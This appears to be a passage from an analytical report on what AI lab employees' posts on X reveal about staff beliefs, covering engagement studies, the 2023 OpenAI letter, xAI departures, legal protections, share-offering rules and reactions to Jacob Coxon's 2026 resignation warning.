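Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, studied optimism about AI more directly by comparing posts that stressed its opportunities with posts that stressed lost jobs. Bose scored each post by its likes, reposts and quotes. Among 392 posts found by keyword, the two kinds scored about the same. Among 96 posts from chosen accounts, the optimistic ones scored 3.1 times as high on average, and in a combined set of 763 posts they scored 4.2 times as high. A similar comparison on Reddit showed no difference.

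The result for the 96 posts is much weaker than it looks. Bose chose ten accounts for each side, but the figures show that all the posts came from three people. The pessimistic posts came from accounts with an average of exactly 725,000 followers. Only one account on that side had that many, that of the journalist Trung Phan, so Phan must have written all 35. The other 61 came from Sam Altman and Sundar Pichai, the chief executives of OpenAI and Google. They got more attention than Phan, but they probably would have whatever the subject.

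Bose tried to correct for audience size and still found a 2.7-fold advantage for the executives. But the correction divides each post's score by the logarithm of the author's follower count, which shrinks a ninefold difference in followers to about 17%. Dividing by the follower count itself would put Phan ahead of the executives, with about three times as much engagement per follower. That would overcorrect, because very large accounts usually get less engagement per follower. The data don't show which correction is right, so the study offers little support for the idea that X favors optimism about AI.

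Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether positive posts get more engagement. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that they did. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) found that in Reddit communities about education, the most negative themes drew the most replies. Posts describing first-hand reactions to AI averaged 37.5 comments, while posts about choosing AI tools averaged 4.7. Posts about AI taking jobs were an exception, as they were gloomy but averaged only 8. Replies can be objections, so a long thread does not mean that readers liked the post.

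X therefore probably does not favor optimism in general, but an employee's own followers might. Someone followed mainly by e/acc supporters and investors will get more likes for excitement than for doubt, and may learn to write more excited posts. Nobody appears to have measured this by sorting lab employees' posts by tone and comparing the responses.

### Mistaking the feed for the staff

Optimists can dominate a feed just by posting more, even if no algorithm favors them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees and 300 of them are optimistic about AI. Sixty of the optimists write ten posts a week each, and 14 of the other 700 employees write two each. The optimists make up 30% of the staff but write 600 of the 628 posts, or 96%. A reader who counted people instead of posts would still find that 60 of the 74 posters, or 81%, were optimists, because neither count includes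 the 926 employees who post nothing.

The optimists' share of posts could also change quickly without anyone changing their mind. If 60 of the other 700 employees wrote ten posts a week, it would fall from 96% to half.

Real social networks are often lopsided in this way. *The voice of few, the opinions of many*, a study of false news about COVID-19 on Twitter, found that 14% of the users who spread it created content and the rest only repeated it. Iyer (2025) points out in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* that research has often found that a tiny minority of users produces most political content.

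Readers tend not to allow for this. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans what share of Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment. Across three studies with 1,090 participants, the average guess was 43%, but the true figure was 3%. Participants were nearly right about how much of Reddit's content those users produced, guessing 38% when the true figure was 33%. An employee at the invented lab who similarly overestimated how many colleagues wrote the posts would see that nearly all the posts were optimistic and wrongly conclude that most colleagues were too.

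The size of this error depends on what counts as severely toxic. The 3% figure is the share of Reddit users who have posted a comment that nine in ten people would find toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, the share rises to 33%, and the guesses look much more accurate. Participants were also judging millions of strangers, whereas lab employees work with some of the people they are judging.

Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group misjudge what the others privately think. A group can then keep following a norm that most of its members dislike. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, a paper about how robots should learn social rules, explains that such a norm can last because people who dislike it believe they are alone and fear being judged, so they say nothing, and their silence misleads everyone else.

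In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how such silence can grow, in a theory called the spiral of silence. People who think they are in the minority speak up less, which makes their view look rarer than it is, so more of them fall silent. At the invented lab, this could hardly change the feed further. If half of the 14 other posters stopped posting, the optimists' share of posts would rise only from 96% to 98%. Silence would matter more in a meeting about whether to release a model, where one objection can change the decision.

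People can also err in the opposite direction. *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* describes the false consensus bias, a tendency to assume that others share one's opinion. A frightened researcher may therefore overestimate how many colleagues are frightened, even if their feed is full of optimism.

The best evidence on AI researchers comes from the NLP survey, because Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how the others would answer. Respondents expected 47% of their peers to agree that existing methods, with enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, the largest gap in the survey. The researchers suggest that popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected what the field as a whole believed.

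This looks very much like pluralistic ignorance about an optimistic view of AI, but the survey did not test whether Twitter caused it. Respondents could have got the same impression from conference talks or the success of large models. They also predicted well how the field would divide over AGI, which 58% considered an important concern for NLP researchers. Most respondents (73%) were academics, and employees of a company that spends billions on scaling might have agreed with the statement far more often. A guess of 47% could then have been too low for them.

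Employees in other industries misjudge one another too, but often only slightly. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* reports a survey in which about 4,600 people gave their own views on five workplace questions and estimated the majority view among employees. Their own views and their estimates differed on every question, by at most 0.55 points on a four-point scale and by only 0.05 on one question.

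No AI lab appears to have published a similar comparison for its own staff. The misperception is probably smaller inside a lab than among its followers on X, because employees also hear one another on Slack and in meetings. By late 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were openly arguing at work about the dangers of AI. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), citing Axios, reports that they debated whether to release their strongest models and even whether to train new ones. Employees who heard that debate would find it hard to believe that all their colleagues were optimists.

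### Whether a perceived norm changes behavior

Student drinking is the standard example of a perceived norm that changes behavior. *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners* reviews research finding that college students consistently overestimate how likely their peers are to binge drink, and that students who overestimate this drink more themselves. Some studies found that students drank less harmfully after learning the true figures, but another failed to replicate this. Heavy drinking may also partly cause the overestimates, since heavy drinkers spend their evenings with other heavy drinkers and may judge the whole campus by them.

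In an experiment with 611 participants, Lee and colleagues told some how few Reddit users post toxic comments and gave the rest a history of Reddit to read. Those who learned the true figure felt better and thought the country was in less moral decline. They were also better at recognizing that other Americans, like them, wanted less harmful content online. But they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general. Correcting a misjudgment of others can therefore change what people think others want without changing their wider outlook. The experiment did not test whether participants behaved differently afterward.

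An engineer who thinks everyone else is enthusiastic might not raise a safety problem before a launch, for fear of looking like a "decel." This is plausible, but no study has tested it. Some employees have spoken up. By his own account, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon took his worries to the company's leaders. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that current Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. The following month, Curi (2026) described in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* how elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies. But the most sought-after researchers can easily find another job, so their frankness doesn't show that a junior employee would feel equally free to speak.

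### The posts of November 2023

OpenAI's staff looked most united in November 2023, after the board fired Altman. Hundreds of employees posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." In *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*, Abrams and Williams (2023) called the posts a copy-and-paste version of "I'm Spartacus," the film scene in which captured slaves each claim to be the man the Romans want. On November 20, more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned, according to Fortune (2023).

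The sentence does not mention Altman, AGI or risk, so an accelerationist, a safety researcher or someone who only wanted to keep a good job could post it sincerely.

Some employees were loyal to Altman. An engineer who had joined OpenAI in 2019 to work on alignment wrote on X that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had earned the engineer's trust "over and over and over again." Others may have believed that the company's mission depended on Altman, or agreed with him about how fast to build AGI.

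Employees also stood to lose a lot of money. They were about to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others, at a valuation of $86 billion for OpenAI. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, one employee later told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake.

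Wccftech, drawing on the same Business Insider report, reported that some people felt pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher who refused to sign, also later said there had been pressure. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not demand an independent board to replace it.

Money best explains why the letter was nearly unanimous, because employees had a financial reason to sign whatever they thought of Altman or AI. Signing was also fairly safe. Altman was expected to go to Microsoft and take staff with him, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Pressure to sign would have grown as the list did. The first signers were defying their board, but after 700 had signed, fewer than 70 employees were holding out, and they might soon have Altman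 back as their boss. Loyalty and belief better explain why some employees signed before they could know that the rest would follow.

Even Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed the call for the board to resign, himself included. The list of signatures did not show who had supported Altman all along and who, like Sutskever, had changed sides.

The episode is the nearest thing to direct evidence that lab employees respond to what their colleagues appear to think. Before deciding whether to sign, they could see on X who had taken a side, and some felt pressured. But colleagues were also calling and messaging one another that weekend, so X may have added little. The pressure was also about who should run the company, so an employee could give in to it without becoming more optimistic about AI.

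OpenAI could partly separate the explanations with records it already has. If recent hires with few shares signed as readily as employees who were about to become rich, money would look less important than it does now.

### Other reasons for optimism

Optimists may simply be more likely to join AI labs. People in the AI industry already sounded positive on Twitter in 2017, five years before ChatGPT and e/acc. In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) used software to count emotional words in posts by AI experts, whom they found through a list of 9,851 accounts. Positive words outnumbered negative ones by about five to one. Industry professionals used more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones than academics did.

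The present posting culture cannot have caused a difference that existed before it. But counting words is a crude way to measure optimism, because "Excited to present our paper" scores as positive and doesn't show whether the author expects AI to go well. Anthropic also recruited many people because they feared AI, so even if people choose labs that suit their views, new staff won't all be optimists.

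Pay could have a similar effect after people join. An employee whose shares will be worth millions if AI succeeds has a motive to believe that it will succeed and do no harm. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. This gap could arise because people adopt views that suit their employer, or just as easily because people who distrust companies stay at universities. Money can also change what people do without changing their opinions, as with the employee who thought little of Altman but wanted his return.

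The posts may also reflect a mood that began at work. Gwern Branwen thought OpenAI's staff were euphoric in January 2025 because their models were improving so fast. If he was right, they would have been excited even without X.

It is unclear whether lab employees are optimistic about how AI will turn out. A person can "feel the AGI" and also fear it, like Sutskever. The posts might therefore be very effective at convincing people of AI's power, and some of those people would become more afraid as a result.

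A lab could test these explanations by surveying recruits before their first day and again six months later, and asking how much they read X. If optimists choose to work at labs, recruits should be optimistic from the start. If pay changes their views, their optimism should rise with the value of their shares, whether or not they use X. If the posts spread optimism, it should rise most among the heaviest readers, though they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

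An experiment would avoid that last problem. The lab could survey all its staff anonymously about the risks of AI and show the results to a randomly chosen half, much as Lee and colleagues did with the figures about Reddit. It could then count how often people in each half raised a safety concern over the next three months. If the employees who saw the results spoke up more, they had probably kept quiet before because they misjudged their colleagues' views.

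## What employers permit, reward and punish

Employees at an AI lab may keep quiet because they misjudge their colleagues, but they may also fear their employer. The labs look tolerant from outside, because their staff joke, boast and warn on X and only a few have reportedly lost a job over it. But when a post goes unpunished, managers may not have noticed it, may have chosen to let it stand, may want more posts like it, or may write such posts themselves.

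Outsiders can't easily tell whether managers permitted a post or overlooked it, because nothing happens in either case. At OpenAI, managers are unlikely to have overlooked a post that spread widely, since Calvin French-Owen reported that someone there would probably read it. They could have missed a gloomy reply with 40 likes. Good evidence of permission would be a written rule allowing such posts, or a critic who kept being paid and promoted after executives had plainly seen the criticism. Evidence of encouragement would be internal messages asking staff to post about a launch, or promotions that reward a large following, but labs rarely publish either. Joining in is the easiest to prove because executives do it in public, though it doesn't show that their staff may do the same.

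### The published rules

The public code of conduct at Google, which owns Google DeepMind, bars employees from disclosing confidential information on social media or giving the impression that they speak for the company without its authorization. Meta's code likewise lets only authorized people speak for the company. Neither code prohibits engineers from predicting that AI will cure cancer or cause human extinction.

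OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear to have published no general rules on staff posting. In 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, but it covers reports of wrongdoing, not everyday posts. OpenAI's Dean Ball has said the company does not censor him, though a junior employee might have a different experience. Both main US stock exchanges require listed companies to publish a code of conduct that covers all employees, so labs may publish more of these rules as they go public.

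Managers have a lot of discretion in applying even a published rule, because "confidential" can mean a secret algorithm or the name of a product everyone already knows about.

### Two departures from xAI

On February 8, 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team, posted his ranking of AI models for writing code. He put three OpenAI models at the top, roughly tied, and placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 just below them, marked "expected, tbd." Four days later he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job, because he had acknowledged that Grok 3 existed.

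*Elon Musk says it's "weird"* (Windows Central, 2025) points out that xAI had already acknowledged the model publicly. De Kraker also refused to describe a feature he had been working on, saying that "would be **actual** confidential information." Elon Musk replied to the resignation post, "That's weird." He could have meant the company's decision or De Kraker's account of it. That account is the only one available, as xAI does not seem to have given its own.

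People already knew Grok 3 existed, but the ranking revealed that an xAI employee expected it to trail OpenAI's best model. De Kraker suspected that this was what had annoyed the company, though he said he didn't know how Grok 3 would perform. A rival could reasonably have taken the ranking as a hint, so xAI may have had an honest reason to want it removed. Threatening to fire him still looks excessive, because OpenAI employees who hinted at a new "omni" model disclosed at least as much, and nobody has reported that they got into trouble.

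Michael Druggan, another xAI employee, lost his job later the same year. TechIssuesToday reports that he blamed this, in a post on X, on "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy." Druggan supports the idea of a "worthy successor," an advanced AI that could matter more morally than humans. PUPUWEB's *Could AI’s Wild Ethics Debate at xAI Impact Your Job Security?* quotes him imagining an AI with "10^100 times the moral significance of a human" and calling it "extremely selfish" to stop such a being. When another user wrote, "I would prefer my child to live," Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh" ("to be honest").

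Druggan, who was not a safety campaigner, apparently lost his job over a post that expressed an extreme form of accelerationism. His view on machines replacing humans is close to that of Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's leading voice. xAI may have objected to the belief itself, which is relevant to the work of someone who builds AI, or only to the embarrassment of him publicly applying it to a stranger's child. If it was only the embarrassment, he could have kept his job by not posting the view on X.

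Both men worked for Musk, who bought Twitter saying that civilization needed a "common digital town square," according to Axios. Their cases show that a chief executive can post constantly, including about unreleased models, while his managers do not give staff the same freedom. Two cases at one company are too few to show that xAI is stricter than its rivals.

### Joshua Achiam and the subpoenas

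Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought he might be endangering his career when he criticized the company on October 10, 2025. That day Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, had accused OpenAI on X of intimidating its critics. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

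Goldman (2025) recounts in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI was demanding all his private communications about SB 53. The company was fighting a lawsuit from Musk and implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode, which Encode denied. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said he had received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma.

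Achiam replied in a thread he described as personal, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was saying so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career." He agreed that Musk was "out to get us," but said OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." The same day, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X as a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit.

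Achiam's thread is the best evidence that OpenAI permits public criticism. Its executives almost certainly saw the thread, since Kwon was posting about the same dispute within hours, and Achiam stayed at the company. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved his small team and made him its chief futurist. That could have been a promotion, a way of moving him aside or an ordinary reorganization, and nothing public connects it with the thread he had written four months earlier.

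His opening words are also evidence, though he may have been exaggerating. If the head of a team could not be sure that such mild criticism was safe, a new engineer would have had more reason to worry. That uncertainty can discourage criticism even if the company never punishes anyone.

### What the law protects

The First Amendment protects speech from the government, but it generally does not stop a private company from firing someone over a post. California, where most of the large US labs have their headquarters, also lets employers dismiss people without giving a reason unless a law forbids it. Several such laws protect some of what lab employees write.

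The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on workers' collective rights, protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It would probably protect two engineers who post about their team's 80-hour weeks. De Kraker's ranking of coding models, however, had nothing to do with working conditions. The act also does not cover supervisors, and Achiam was probably one because he led a team.

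Criticism of an employer's product has less legal protection. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the firing, for disloyalty, of technicians at a North Carolina television station who had handed out leaflets attacking its programs. The technicians were in a contract dispute with the station, but the leaflets didn't mention it. A lab employee who posts that a model is dangerous, without connecting this to how the company treats its staff, is in a similar position.

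California gives more protection to political activity. Employers there may not control their employees' political activity or threaten to fire them for it, and the state's highest court has interpreted the term to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. Employees who call for stricter AI laws therefore have a better legal defense than those who only say their company is reckless.

Some OpenAI employees have used this freedom to oppose the company's president, Greg Brockman. Seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money to influence elections, and it supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for leading AI companies. Its founders created it partly to counter Leading the Future,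 a network to which Brockman and his wife have donated $25 million.

Other employees complained internally. One told the newsletter Transformer that staff had pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's links to Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May 2026. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the network on June 1, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the employees, who had won this concession without needing to post on X.

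Whistleblower laws also favor complaints made outside X. California protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with the power to investigate it. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company in a California court, claiming that it fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly told his supervisors that it was neglecting safety in its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that, by his account, he was about to present his concerns to xAI's leaders when it fired him. Kim still has to prove his case, but it would probably be harder to prove if he had complained only on X.

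SB 53 goes further for a small group of employees. Since January 2026 it has protected those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which excludes most engineers at a lab. They can report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but not those who post the same warning publicly.

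### The contracts OpenAI dropped

Until 2024, OpenAI had a much stronger way to silence people who left. In May of that year Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. For some, these shares were worth far more than their annual salary. Sam Altman wrote on X that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI then removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

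Anthropic acknowledged that summer that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, and said it would not enforce them. Contracts like these affect current staff too, since an engineer who expects to leave in a year or two has a reason to avoid a quarrel now. They are also one-sided, because people who sign them can still praise the company.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking the companies to allow criticism and stop enforcing agreements that forbid it. All four signatories who were still at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, OpenAI's Leo Gao signed "Pacing the Frontier" under his own name, and Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's resignation warning. Employees probably found it easier to speak openly because those agreements had been dropped and lab executives had begun to call for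 caution themselves.

### Posting before a share offering

Lawyers usually want a company's staff to stay quiet before it first sells shares to the public. US securities law forbids a company to offer shares until it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and regulators can treat publicity that excites investors as an illegal offer. When Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 offering, Google added the text to its prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors.

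A company may still announce that it is planning an offering, but only in very limited terms. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It cited the rule that allows such notices, said it had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and said the notice was "not an offer to sell securities." OpenAI announced its own confidential filing a week later, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that by September, Altman was calling an OpenAI listing "ill-advised," while Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion.

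These rules restrict optimists more than critics. An employee's post that the next model will astonish everyone might help sell shares, and regulators could ask whether the company was behind it, whereas a post that the company's technology may kill everyone is unlikely to attract investors. The law does not bar every employee from posting on a personal account, though a cautious lawyer may ask them all to say nothing.

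Warnings create a different legal problem, because a company must not mislead investors about its risks. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that if Anthropic's filing played down the danger to humanity, public statements by one of the company's own alignment leaders would contradict it. In the prospectus, which became public on October 26, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

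The employees' posts made it harder for Anthropic to leave out such a warning. The company would probably have included one anyway, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Anthropic limited the banks working on its offering to four-person teams and barred those bankers from working for OpenAI for six months, according to a Reuters report described in *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Its researchers kept warning the public during the same months. Since Anthropic evidently knew how to impose restrictions, this suggests that it chose to allow the warnings or judged that a ban would do more damage than the posts.

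Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirized this second possibility with a spoof prospectus, in which an AI company lets employees post freely and admits that they may quit if it stops them from alarming everyone "on a random Tuesday." No lab is known to have such a clause in its contracts, but the economic reasoning is sound. A researcher whom every competitor wants to hire can quit over a gag order, and would probably post about it on X.

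### Executives who join in, and the purchase of TBPN

Altman posted a photograph of strawberries to hint at a new model, and he joked with Beff Jezos about acceleration. Employees who see these posts will reasonably assume that their chief executive doesn't mind the style. More executives are joining X, including John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, but Axios describes them as using it to make major AI announcements, which is very different from joking about AGI.

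An engineer who copies an executive's joke about a product may not share the executive's authority to disclose it. Altman could post a photograph hinting at the model that became o1 because he also decided when to release it. An engineer who posted the same photograph without asking would have been guessing at what the company would accept.

Labs could encourage posting more directly by rewarding it, but none appears to have said that it counts followers in hiring or promotion. Employees would have reason to post even if their managers were indifferent, because a well-known account brings rewards from outside the lab, such as job offers and investors for a future start-up.

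In April 2026, OpenAI paid a great deal of money for TBPN, a talk show that belongs to the same online world as these posts. The hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, discuss the day's news from X and interview founders and executives. The price is hard to explain by the number of viewers alone, and Axios attributes the value of such shows to the AI insiders who watch them. OpenAI was probably paying to reach the engineers it wants to hire and the founders it wants as customers.

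The purchase shows that OpenAI values the conversation on X, but it doesn't show which opinions the company wants to hear there. OpenAI said the show would keep its editorial independence. One could check this by comparing how often TBPN invited OpenAI's critics, and how long it spent on bad news about the company, in the six months before and after the sale. A fall in both would suggest that the sale had made the coverage friendlier, even if no executive told the hosts what to say.

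### Whether optimists and critics get the same treatment

The known cases do not fit the suspicion that labs reward cheerful posts and punish dissent. Neither of the men who left xAI over their posts had warned about safety. Achiam criticized OpenAI's conduct and kept his job, and roon kept posting after he attacked GPT-4o. Kevin Weil, posting optimistically, made a false claim about the Erdős problems, and no one reported that OpenAI had disciplined him for it.

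These cases are far too few to settle the question. If a lab punished half of the employees who criticized it in public, three critics would still all escape punishment one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so that outcome would not be very surprising. Thirty critics would almost never all escape under that policy, and even if the lab punished only one critic in ten, all 30 would escape only about 4% of the time.

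The cases that become public are also unusual. De Kraker's did because he refused to delete his post. If an employee had received the same demand and obeyed, the only sign would have been a missing post, and employees delete posts for many other reasons. Such requests may be much more common than firings, and they could fall mostly on critics without outsiders noticing. Critics who expect trouble may never post.

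A confidentiality rule can favor optimists even when managers apply it fairly. An employee can post "Feel the AGI" without revealing anything about the lab's work. A critic who posts only that safety work is inadequate will sound vague, and to be convincing may have to say which test a model failed or which warning an executive ignored. Those details are usually confidential, so critics may have to choose between being vague and breaking the rule.

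De Kraker ranked an unreleased xAI model below its competitors, and a better test is whether xAI would have objected if he had ranked it first. A lab's communications staff could check this at their own company by collecting every post from the past year that mentioned an unreleased model, sorting the posts into flattering and unflattering, and counting how many of each they had asked employees to delete. They would need to compare employees of similar rank, because a vice president can get away with more than a new hire. If they had asked employees to delete 30% of the unflattering posts and 5% of the flattering ones, and both groups revealed about the same amount of secret information, the company would be punishing unflattering opinions rather than leaks.

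## How outsiders read employees' posts

Outsiders rarely learn which posts a lab has asked its employees to delete, so they judge the lab by the posts they can see. A reader who infers a lab's attitude to risk from a post assumes, usually without saying so, that the post states what its author believes, that the belief is typical of the staff, and that the staff's beliefs guide the company's decisions. For example, someone who reads a researcher's joke about doomers and concludes that the lab is careless has made all three assumptions.

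Each of these assumptions can be wrong. Sam Altman was making fun of a rumor when he wrote that AGI "has been achieved internally," and an e/acc tag can be little better than chance as a guide to the user's views. The most vocal employees may not be typical either, since Calvin French-Owen found more safety work at OpenAI than people who read its critics might expect. Even when most employees agree, they may have no say, because a few executives decide when to train and release a model. Employees do sometimes get their way, as when their complaints led OpenAI to distance itself from the political network that Greg Brockman funds.

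These assumptions need different kinds of evidence. How much an author lost by posting is a fair guide to whether they were sincere. A survey or a long list of signatures is a better guide to what the staff think than any single post. Only the company's decisions can show whether its leaders agreed.

### What Jacob Coxon claimed

A huge audience encountered this reasoning when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of September 8, 2026, he posted a seven-message thread on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc reported that he was leaving the industry.

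Much of the thread was about other people's beliefs. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He denied that any of this was a marketing stunt. Readers could not check the private remarks, so at first they had only his word for them.

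As Stanciuc explains, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as writing that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. He had suggested a remedy, but it was one that governments, not frightened readers, could carry out.

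Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* disputed Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous, pointing to greenhouse gas emissions and to an ongoing war involving the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Those dangers already exist, while the AI that Coxon fears does not. His comparison makes sense only if he meant the chance that everyone dies, and even then it is a judgment he could not prove.

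### How his colleagues replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

The admission about the plan is more informative than the 10% estimate, though the estimate is more startling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given a similar figure, so the public knew that people at the top of the company thought in such numbers. The estimate is also a personal judgment, since there is no data on past superintelligences from which to calculate it. Hubinger is one of the people best placed to know whether Anthropic currently has a plan.

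Some retellings overstated Hubinger's reply. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic was "not on a path" to finding a plan, omitting Hubinger's word "clearly." A summary of paddo's post puts the risk at over 10% "this decade," but Hubinger wrote "the next decade," which runs to 2036.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones. He began his post by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him without that disclaimer and introduced him as the company's lead for scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. His job title gave his words authority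 that the disclaimer would have limited.

The remark about seniority matters because senior people make the decisions. But it is one person's impression, and a safety researcher probably hears most from executives who care about safety. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that it was a time for "extreme caution," and two safety staff members said the labs should slow down.

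These replies are good evidence that Coxon did not invent his colleagues' fears, but much weaker evidence of how many people share them. If only 5% of the staff at a company with 2,000 employees agreed with him, that would still be 100 people, more than enough to produce three replies. Employees who disagreed also had little reason to argue with a departing colleague in front of 100 million viewers.

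The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" is better evidence on this point. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading labs signed it, including co-founders of Anthropic. The signers asked only for help building the means to slow AI down, which someone could support without expecting extinction. But Marks, who signed it, says that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the point of the statement.

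### Why this thread spread so far

The first post in Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views on September 9, over 150 million the next day and 169 million by September 13. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, wrote when he quit in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." His resignation thread reached 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril," which got about a million views in two days.

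A post on X can have more views than viewers, because X counts a view each time it displays the post. One person who scrolls past it three times can add three views. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. For that to be right, four out of five of the people who use X on their phones each day would have had to see the thread that night.

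Coxon's post had 164,000 reposts by September 13, or about one for every 1,000 views. Sharma's had about 5,000, or one for every 200 views. The figures are rounded and the posts were different ages, but they suggest that X showed Coxon's warning to many people who were only curious, while Sharma's stayed mostly among readers who already cared.

paddo thinks the thread spread because serving employees confirmed it, turning one man's claim into a disclosure. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, there was no public backlash against AI for the warning to join. By September 2026 there was one, over data centers. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade," a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. The original claim can be true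 or false, and a cascade can begin by accident, for instance because a few large accounts happened to share a post early.

Coxon's warning got about 28 times as many views as Leike's. The replies, the backlash and luck could all have contributed, but it's impossible to tell from a single event how much each did. None of them made Coxon's warning truer than Leike's. Leike's was probably better evidence about one company, because he had helped run the safety work he was describing and was criticizing how OpenAI already behaved, while Coxon was mostly predicting where an industry would end up.

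### His tenure, his money and the press

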